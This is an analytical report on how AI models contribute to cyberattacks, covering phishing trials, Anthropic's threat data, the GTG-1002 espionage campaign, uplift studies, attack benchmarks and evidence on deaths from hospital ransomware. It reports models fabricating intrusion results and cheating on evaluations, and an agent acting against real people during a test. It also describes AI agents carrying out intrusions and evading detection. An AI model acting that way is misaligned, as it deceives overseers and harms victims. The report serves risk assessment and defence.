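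| Type of email | How personal it was | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | Slightly | 12% |
| Written by human experts | One email for the whole group | 54% |
| Written by a model | A different email for each person | 54% |
| Written by a model with human help | A different email for each person | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, 12% is three people and 54% is 13 or 14. That gap is too large to attribute to chance. But the true rate behind a measured 54% could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 73%, so the trial is too small to establish that the model and the experts were equally good. The experts also had a harder job because they had to write one message to suit everyone. An expert who researched each person might have done better, though it would have taken far longer.

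The time saved is the more important result. The model's automated web searches found accurate and useful information about 88% of the participants. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing large audiences up to 50 times as profitable, provided that attackers recover the cost of building the system. Murray and colleagues would call this volume uplift, because a criminal who once had time to research only company directors could now research many more people.

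The participants were easier targets than most people because they had agreed to receive emails from strangers and had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field. Defenders can use models too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the result is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 15%. An office would soon turn off a filter that blocked 15% of its real mail.

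The models in this trial are two years old, and newer ones would be hard to test in the same way. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a study from 2026, asked people to rate how suspicious emails looked, because testing the emails on their targets would have raised "substantial ethical concerns". A person can find an email plausible and still not click, so these ratings can't replace the click rates that Heiding and colleagues measured.

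### What 832 banned accounts used a model for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study for Anthropic, examines what attackers choose to do with a model, which a phishing trial cannot show. It covers 832 accounts that automated safeguards and human investigators found, and that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned others too, but the study includes only those with enough detail to classify. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the summary to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. This produced 13,873 observations.

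Most people used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of the accounts, 560 (67.3%) used it to write malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network. Between the first and second halves of the year, use shifted somewhat towards the later stages of an attack. Phishing fell by 8.6%, and searches for valid user accounts inside networks that attackers had already entered rose by 8.9%.

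Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for how threatening the user appears to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Damage did not necessarily rise by the same amount. Murray and colleagues multiply the factors in their formula, so an attacker with no chance of success has an expected harm of zero. Guru and colleagues add theirs so that an account with working malicious software but no known victim still gets a substantial score. That makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, and they state that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more people of low and middling skill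 asking for help inside live networks, which better detection alone would not obviously produce.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users had the model help with about 16 different methods on average, and the most skilled with about 20. Anthropic attributes this small difference to the model now being able to do the technical work for users. This is plausible, but the study has no figures from before people had such models. It also counts only what people used Claude for, so it may miss many methods that experts used without a model and include methods that beginners asked about but never used successfully. Skill also predicted the rest of the risk score only weakly, with a correlation of 0.28.

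*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that the study probably understates what the best attackers do, since they may deliberately avoid Anthropic's models. The firm also cites a review by the telecoms company Verizon, in which attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of security breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Models may have contributed to that rise by helping people exploit flaws, but the percentages alone cannot show whether they did.

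### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

One case stood out from the 832 accounts, with the maximum score of 100. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, inside its own software, which divided the work among many copies of the model.

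People chose the targets. Claude then studied several of them at once and looked for weaknesses without further guidance. When it found one, it wrote up its findings, and a person decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. In Anthropic's example, the model worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

People also decided whether Claude could use stolen login details to go deeper into a network. Claude then searched the victim's data and sorted it by its value as intelligence. At one technology company, this stage took Claude two to six hours. A person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results and made the final decision about what to take. Anthropic found evidence that the group later handed its access to other teams, who could go on spying.

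Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, carrying out most of the steps between those decisions. The estimate comes from the pattern and pace of the activity, which peaked at several operations per second, far faster than a person could work. This figure doesn't measure responsibility for the outcome, because a person might take only two minutes to approve a break-in at a government agency that wouldn't happen without that approval.

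Anthropic could confirm only a handful of successful intrusions. One problem was that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported obtaining login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported finding, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Checking also takes skill, and someone who cannot tell a real discovery from an invented one gains much less from such a model.

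Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002 used about 30 methods, no more than some low-risk accounts. They attribute the difference to software the group built around the model to link the stages of the attack. The attackers' skill may have gone into building that software, but others can copy it once it exists. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that several attackers had used publicly available software of the same kind.

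Outsiders could check very little of this account. The 2025 report names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies could have searched for in their records. It also doesn't compare the attack with what the same group achieved before it used Claude. The attribution to China and the 80% to 90% estimate therefore rest on Anthropic's word. The company has a commercial interest in its models seeming powerful, but it also had a reason not to publicise that spies had used one for a break-in. Anthropic informed the authorities and affected organisations, and it thought the case probably reflected how attackers use other advanced models.

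### The cases from September 2026

The September 2026 report that described the propaganda operations also covers cyberattacks that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it includes technical traces for several of them. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of a method that the Russian group in the table used, which gives the report some outside support.

| Attackers, as Anthropic describes them | Targets | Results that Anthropic reports |
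|---|---|---|
| Group linked to Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Email from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Companies including a technology provider, an airline and an energy firm | Over a terabyte of data from the technology provider; data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company |
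| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company; citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and financial firms, then about 30 AI companies | About 26 gigabytes from one victim; no access to the unreleased Claude model that the attacker wanted |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, including European political parties and media | Access to at least 14 of them; about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

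Speed is the clearest change. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another breach, attackers took more than 2,100 login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning would have learned of the first attack only after it was over.

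Anthropic concludes more broadly that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an attack. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, investigators for decades treated a polished operation as a sign of a government and a crude one as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. That inference worked because a long campaign against many victims took a team of specialists that few groups other than governments could pay for, whereas the French-speaking activist ran such a campaign alone.

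The claim is convincing as a warning about attribution, though investigators still have other clues. Anthropic linked the Russian group to its government through the group's targets, its methods and earlier public reports. The evidence that skill has stopped mattering is weaker. One of the operators in the Chinese case had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The activist built several specialised tools with Claude's help. These people could do far more than they could have alone, but they knew what to ask for. Anthropic also picked notable cases rather than typical ones, as it did with the propaganda operations.

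The attackers relied on stolen passwords, known flaws and phishing, as intruders have for years, and the model mostly reduced the work involved. A small company that was once not worth a criminal's time may become worth attacking when an agent does most of the work. This could lead to many more small thefts without making a catastrophe more likely.

People still made the decisions they cared about most, such as whom to attack and how to make money from the results. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches, so more autonomous attacks were not necessarily worse. The harm it reports is theft, extortion and the exposure of private information. The closest case to physical interference was at the energy company, where the criminals who broke in claimed they could control customers' home electric car chargers. Anthropic does not report that they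 did so.

### What happens when novices try

None of these cases shows what the attackers would have achieved without a model. Trials with volunteers can, and researchers have run several.

In an early study, 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour on a hacking exercise with ordinary search tools and then an hour with Llama 3 405B, the company's largest model at the time. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, found that the model did not significantly increase how much of the exercise people completed, and that it helped novices only marginally. Everyone used the model second, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result, and the researchers acknowledged that they could have detected only large effects.

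*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. RAND recruited 157 people, from novices to people with technical backgrounds, and let half of them use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three simulated attacks, each from start to finish.

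On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five points among technical participants. But most of the trial's estimates of how much AI helped were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, a difference that could also have been due to chance. AI helped most at the start of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave people enough basic knowledge, or enough encouragement, to keep going, but helped them less with the later steps.

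The models' safeguards also hindered people. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of the people refused had to ask again at least three times. The trial therefore measured how much models help novices when safeguards are in place. Someone using an open-weight model without safeguards would not face these refusals, though that model might also be less capable.

In hacking competitions, by contrast, experts seem to gain more from models than novices do. In a large contest run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 teams without them, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) adds that experienced teams gained a great deal while less skilled ones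 did worse. Teams registered either with or without agents, so those with agents may have been stronger to begin with, and Hack The Box published the results itself. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) suggests a reason why experts gain more. In an in-person contest, experts gave the model detailed technical instructions and got better results, while novices' poor instructions led to errors and failed tasks.

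The two patterns may be compatible. Any explanation helps a beginner a lot when they are stuck on the first step of an easy task, but a hard task requires someone to notice when the model is wrong, as the operators of GTG-1002 had to. However, the difference between novices and technical participants in RAND's trial was so uncertain that it may not be real.

RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models that were publicly available in April 2026. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions that required no real knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a process stalled. In the earlier trial, people had up to eight hours and a chatbot, and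 almost none of them solved the harder challenges.

This makes the reassuring part of the first trial out of date, but it is a different kind of evidence. No novices took part, and both the models and the way of using them had changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. One agent also built on progress that a different model had already made on the same system. No one defended the target systems, whereas a real company may detect an intruder and respond. Sperisen and colleagues think that unskilled people will very soon be able to exploit many systems with known, unfixed flaws, if they cannot already. Testing that would take a trial in which novices used agents against a network with people defending it, which neither RAND study did.

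## How well models carry out attacks in tests

Tests like the one RAND ran on AI agents measure what a model can do when given some tools, a target and little or no human help. Researchers use three main kinds. In a security puzzle, the model has to get past some protection to reach a hidden piece of text, which proves that it succeeded. In an exploitation test, it looks for a flaw in real software or turns a known flaw into a working attack. On a cyber range, a simulated computer network, it has to carry out every step of an attack.

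Puzzles are easy to mark and isolate a single skill, but each is guaranteed to have a solution, unlike a real target. Exploitation tests are more realistic because they use software that people actually run, though breaking into one program is only part of an intrusion. A cyber range tests whether a model can link the steps of an intrusion, recover from mistakes and keep going for hours, but its builders put the weaknesses there for the model to find.

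### Security puzzles

In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Before April 2025, no model could solve AISI's expert puzzles, which are meant for people with at least ten years' experience. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them in 73% of attempts.

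A model can know more about security without being better at using that knowledge. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, found that Nova Premier answered more questions about security than its predecessor but was no better at solving 40 public puzzles. It often described a sensible plan and then failed to carry it out. Amazon's content filters also blocked some of its attempts, so the score reflects the effect of the filters as well as the model's ability.

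Other companies' models soon closed that gap. Zhang and colleagues' *Cybench* (2024) is a public set of 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions, of which Anthropic uses 35. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 89% on a single attempt. Opus 4.6, released three months later, solved all of them. The solutions may have been in the training data, but even if they weren't, a test that every leading model passes can't show which one is better. OpenAI has retired its own puzzles for this reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

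### Flaws in real software

OpenAI now relies more on exploitation tests. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 publicly known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and measures how close the model gets to full control. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning setting.

OpenAI thinks Astra's memory of old flaws may have inflated its 100% score. In one task, Astra could not make the assigned flaw work, so it recalled a different one and got in that way. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's results. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the second test may also have been scored more strictly. The 100% means that at least one of five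 attempts succeeded for every flaw, whereas OpenAI describes the newer results as success rates, which may count each attempt separately. Astra also broke in through two flaws that nobody had reported before, so it cannot have remembered them.

Unknown flaws are especially valuable to an attacker because no fix exists. OpenAI had Astra look for them in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. Astra could run up to 64 subagents at once and had the programs' source code. Human experts watched for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took up to 12 hours and would let someone with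 limited access to a computer gain more control of it.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity after tests that included one by Irregular, an outside security company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The main part of the evaluation used 226 challenges on real software and devices, with no planted flaws. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86.

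| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, rated easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, rated medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, rated hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, rated elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| Long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
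| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular sorted the real systems by how hard it expected them to be, but the results only partly matched that order. Sol did about equally badly at the three lower levels, and Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. People's estimates of difficulty evidently don't reliably predict which challenges a model will fail.

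Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target. For its browser test, it switched off a layer of protection that an attacker would normally have to defeat. Irregular's finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that Astra successfully attacked the public version of a browser with its protections in place. The two companies may have chosen different targets, or the model may have needed the 41 hours that OpenAI gave it. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI withholds the names of its targets while their users may still be at risk.

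Despite that disagreement, the change within a few months is large. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's test results, reports that Mythos Preview found no new way to attack a properly configured, up-to-date environment. In September, Anthropic said two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any it had released.

### A simulated company network

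AISI built a test range called "The Last Ones" to measure whether a model can take over a whole network. The range has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps over all ten. The three complete attempts were 32 steps each, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18. Those failures therefore got only slightly further than the average attempt by Opus 4.6, and most of Mythos Preview's lead came from its three complete attempts.

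AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the following month, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. With so few attempts, this difference could be due to chance. The evidence of improvement is stronger on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had never completed it, but the newer one did so in three of ten attempts. Anthropic kept the same name for the improved model, so a test result can go out of date even when the product appears unchanged.

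GPT-5.5's success suggests that the gains are not limited to one company's models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* attributes this point to AISI. By October 2026 AISI had listed no range results on its blog for GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The nearest substitute for Astra is Irregular's set of ten long attacks. Astra completed nine of them at least once. Those attacks differ from AISI's, so the 59% average cannot be compared with six out of ten.

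The results also depend on how much computation the testers allow. They measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. A criminal or government with more money could let the model continue.

### Progress measured in expert time

There are too few ranges to show a trend, so AISI tracks progress with its shorter tasks. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would take. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Models generally fail more often on longer tasks. AISI uses each model's successes and failures to estimate its 80% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

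Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed in four out of five attempts at tasks like AISI's that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model takes. That is a low success rate for any one step of a long attack. If a model had an 80% chance at each of 32 independent steps and could try each only once, it would complete them all less than once in a thousand attempts. Models can finish a 32-step cyber range partly because they can retry steps that fail.

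AISI then fits a curve to the horizons of the best models over time, which shows how long the horizon takes to double. In November 2025 it estimated eight months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the whole period since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length before answering first appeared. The growth over a year follows from the doubling time:

**growth in one year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)**

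A modest disagreement about the doubling time soon leads to a large one about what models can do. If a 16-minute horizon doubles every eight months, it reaches 45 minutes after one year and about two hours after two. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it reaches 94 minutes after one year and about nine hours after two.

The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gives doubling times of 4.1 to 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and estimated a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus measured the length of the tasks that models complete 50% of the time, which was about three hours of expert work for the best models it tested.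 For software engineering in general, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI does not know whether these results were a single jump or the start of faster growth, and its tasks are too easy to show which. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit on the ranges. Without that cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

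### What the tests leave out

In AISI's ranges, the attacker starts inside the network. The ranges have no security staff, no software for spotting intruders, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

The missing alarms could matter a great deal. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time when nobody is watching. If defenders had a 5% chance of detecting and stopping the attack at each step, only 19% of attempts would escape them, and the model would finish about 12% of the time. With a 1% chance at each step, it would still finish about 43% of the time. No published range result shows which chance is more realistic. Irregular's results give some reason to think that defenders would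 make a difference, because avoiding detection was the only skill it tested that hardly improved between Sol and Astra. AISI is planning ranges with live monitoring and a response to intruders, which would be far more informative than another completed attack on an undefended network.

Tests of ability also don't show how often a member of the public could get the same help, because released models refuse some requests, as participants in RAND's trial found. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI ran this test on its own product, and a refusal rate doesn't translate directly into a number of attacks prevented. But the refusals do mean that Astra's most alarming scores overstate what an ordinary customer could do with it.

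The Cooling Tower simulation is also weak evidence of how well models can attack industrial equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck among the office computers, so its failure showed almost nothing about how it would handle the machinery. The newer version's three successes show that it could complete this one simulation, but a real site might have equipment the model has never encountered and operators who notice when something behaves strangely.

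Other features of the tests lower the scores. AISI gives models simple supporting software and, on the short tasks, few tokens, so that it can compare results from year to year. A real attacker would have no reason to accept those limits. Cheating can raise scores. AISI has found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and in one routine test agents took action against real people and organisations. A model that gets the answer through a fault in the test has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure, though the ability to find such faults would also be useful to a hacker.

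### How far behind open models are

The scores so far come mostly from closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. Developers don't have this control over open-weight models, so the time defenders have to prepare depends on how soon those models catch up.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the leading open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the leading open models can.

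How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On the range "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched a closed model five months older on the short tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber tasks. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. Still, a long attack is closer to what a real intruder has to do, and both open models did relatively worse at it.

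They were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could run about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Against many poorly protected targets, this could considerably raise the number of attempts in Murray and colleagues' formula, though it would not help with a step that DeepSeek can never complete.

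The lag applies only to the most capable open models. Apertus 1.5, which a group led by Swiss universities released in 2026, comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that fully open models like this are still less capable than other open-weight models. An attacker who wanted an open model would pick a stronger one.

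The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, outperformed GLM-5.2 and set a new record among open-weight models. Its safeguards did not block help with cyberattacks. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that the model performed significantly below the newest closed models.

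AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, but warns against using this to predict when they will match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI compared the open models with closed ones from before April, and to match Mythos Preview they would need a jump as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. If the lag did hold, open models would match it between August and November.

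## From computer intrusion to deaths

A model that completes one of AISI's ranges has taken control of a simulated network. In a real network, several more things would have to happen before anyone died. The intruder would have to reach a system that lives depend on, such as a hospital's records or the controls of a power grid. The interference would have to have a physical effect, such as a blackout or a patient not getting a drug. Backups and manual control would have to fail, because most such systems can keep working somehow without their computers. Recovery would also have to be slow, since a hospital can get through an hour without mains electricity far more easily than a month.

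Most intrusions meet none of these conditions. The thefts that Anthropic described in September 2026 exposed people's records but did not stop anything that kept those people alive. An intrusion that forces a hospital to work on paper for two weeks partly meets all four, and a few patients may die as a result. Thousands of deaths would probably require a failure that affected a whole region and lasted longer than the region's backups.

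### Ransomware in hospitals

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its systems so that attackers can demand payment to restore access. Its effect on hospitals is the best-documented link between cyberattacks and deaths, although individual cases are hard to prove. In Alabama, a family sued a hospital over the death of their baby, who was born there during a 2019 attack. WAMC's *A cyberattack on one hospital can disrupt an entire network* (2023) mentions "a handful of deaths" linked to such attacks. Michigan Public (2023) calls most of the evidence anecdotal and says hospitals share little because of privacy laws and fear of lawsuits.

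Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, looked for the deaths in insurance claims instead. They linked a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. Their earlier working paper (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) used the same method, with a database of 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021 that affected 163 hospitals.

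A hospital under attack turns some patients away, so the people it admits that week may differ from its usual patients. The researchers therefore concentrated on people who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack. They compared them with patients who had gone home or died in the previous five weeks. That comparison is unfair by itself, because very sick people stay longer and are more likely to be in hospital on any given day. To correct for this, the researchers measured the same gap at hospitals in the same state but a different region, and subtracted it:

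**effect of the attack = (death rate of patients present − death rate of earlier patients) at attacked hospitals − the same difference at other hospitals**

The method works if hospitals cannot anticipate an attack, and the researchers found no hospital characteristic that consistently predicted when attacks happened. In the published version, Neprash and colleagues estimate that an attack raised the in-hospital death rate by 1.27 percentage points, about a third of the average rate of 3.74%. When they instead used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison group, the increase was 1.40 points, or 38% of an average rate of 3.64%.

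The most commonly quoted estimate, reported by SecureWorld (2024), is that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in those six years. Paubox, an email security company, traces it to an earlier version of the analysis. In the working paper, mortality rose by 0.77 percentage points against one comparison group and 1.2 against the other, and the smaller increase narrowly missed statistical significance. These increases match the quoted range if about 5,500 of the patients in the data were in hospital when an attack began, since 0.77% of 5,500 is 42 and 1.2% is 66. With the same number of patients, the published effects would imply 70 to 77 deaths, so the quoted range may be slightly too low.

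The estimate also leaves out younger patients, and the database misses attacks that nobody reported. On the other hand, McGlave and colleagues found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the people who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after going home, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell. Even if the true total were ten times the commonly cited range, it would be several hundred deaths over six years, in a country where hospitals treat millions of people every year.

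Deaths were more common where the disruption was worse. In the 31 attacks that led hospitals to turn away ambulances or delay scheduled care, the working paper's estimates were 1.28 and 1.87 points. Among Black patients, the estimates were about 2.2 points. The researchers connect this with other evidence that Black patients suffer most when hospitals are under strain.

When a cyberattack disrupts a hospital, neighbouring hospitals can take in its emergency patients. The American Hospital Association (2023) describes a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021 that lengthened waits at two nearby emergency departments. According to WAMC, those departments had over 600 extra arrivals and more than twice as many strokes. But across all the attacks in their data, McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients without a detectable rise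 in deaths among their own patients. An attack that disabled every hospital in a region at once would remove that protection.

### A power cut and a worldwide outbreak

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies, according to American government investigators. It was the first power cut known to have been caused by a cyberattack. The first two conditions held, since people depend on electricity to stay alive in winter and the effect was physical. The other two did not hold, because staff went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, and the longest cuts lasted about six hours. Nobody has publicly attributed a death to the attack.

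In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. The American and British governments blame the Russian military for the attack. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk reported losses of $250 million to $300 million. Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time, later told Wired that no one had died.

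He can only have meant that nobody knew of any. Doctors expect some hospital patients to die, so a few extra deaths don't stand out. Researchers needed hundreds of thousands of insurance records to detect the ones that followed ransomware attacks. Few deaths from other cyberattacks are known, partly because few researchers have counted them this way. But an attack that killed thousands would be much harder to miss.

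### Large losses, few known deaths

A computer outage costs an organisation money immediately, but usually causes deaths only if the backups also fail. In 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes insurance payments for American hospitals. Among hospitals that received relief funding, Medicare revenue fell by an average of 66% over six weeks, according to the University of Minnesota. However, the attack disrupted payments rather than treatment, and relief funding exceeded the lost revenue at most of these hospitals.

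The number of deaths also depends on what attackers want. Criminals want a ransom, and a death brings them more police attention but no more money. Governments have the most skilled hackers, but they have mostly used them for spying or limited disruption. One explanation is that a state that killed many civilians through a cyberattack would risk retaliation, perhaps with conventional weapons. If that is why the death toll is low, states may be able to do more harm than they have so far. A model that gave similar abilities to a terrorist group would then be more dangerous than the past suggests, because the group might want to kill civilians and have no territory to defend.

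The war in Ukraine is some evidence against relying too heavily on restraint as an explanation. Since 2022 Russia has shown little reluctance to leave Ukrainian civilians without heating or light, but it has done most of the damage to the power grid with missiles and drones. A state that already has missiles may find them more dependable, since engineers can often restart a system that hackers have switched off but must rebuild one that a missile has destroyed. Restraint probably explains part of the record, and the difficulty of causing lasting physical damage through a computer explains another part. That difficulty would remain if less cautious people gained the same skills, but the restraint would not.

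### SaferAI's nine risk models

Most of these events happened before attackers had useful AI models, so they cannot show how much AI adds to the danger. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published estimates of that increase for SaferAI, a French non-profit. They built nine risk models, each for a particular kind of attacker and target, and classified attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 for hobbyists to OC5 for the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

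| Attackers' level | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and email fraud |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion; breaking into organisations and selling the access |
| OC3 | Making services unavailable; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5 | Espionage |

The analysis excludes attacks by hobbyists on critical infrastructure as unrealistic. It pairs small and large targets to examine whether AI enables an attacker to succeed against better-defended victims.

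Murray and colleagues took the numbers for their baseline without AI from government agencies, police, security companies and past cases, and an expert reviewed each set. They then used benchmark scores as indicators of how much a language model would change each factor in the expected-harm formula. The two benchmarks were Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For each benchmark, they ranked the tasks by difficulty and treated the hardest task a model could solve as a measure of its ability. An estimator then judged, for example, how many more attacks a criminal group would attempt each year if its model could solve a task of that difficulty.

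Nine cybersecurity experts made these judgements for one scenario. They gave estimates with uncertainty ranges, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

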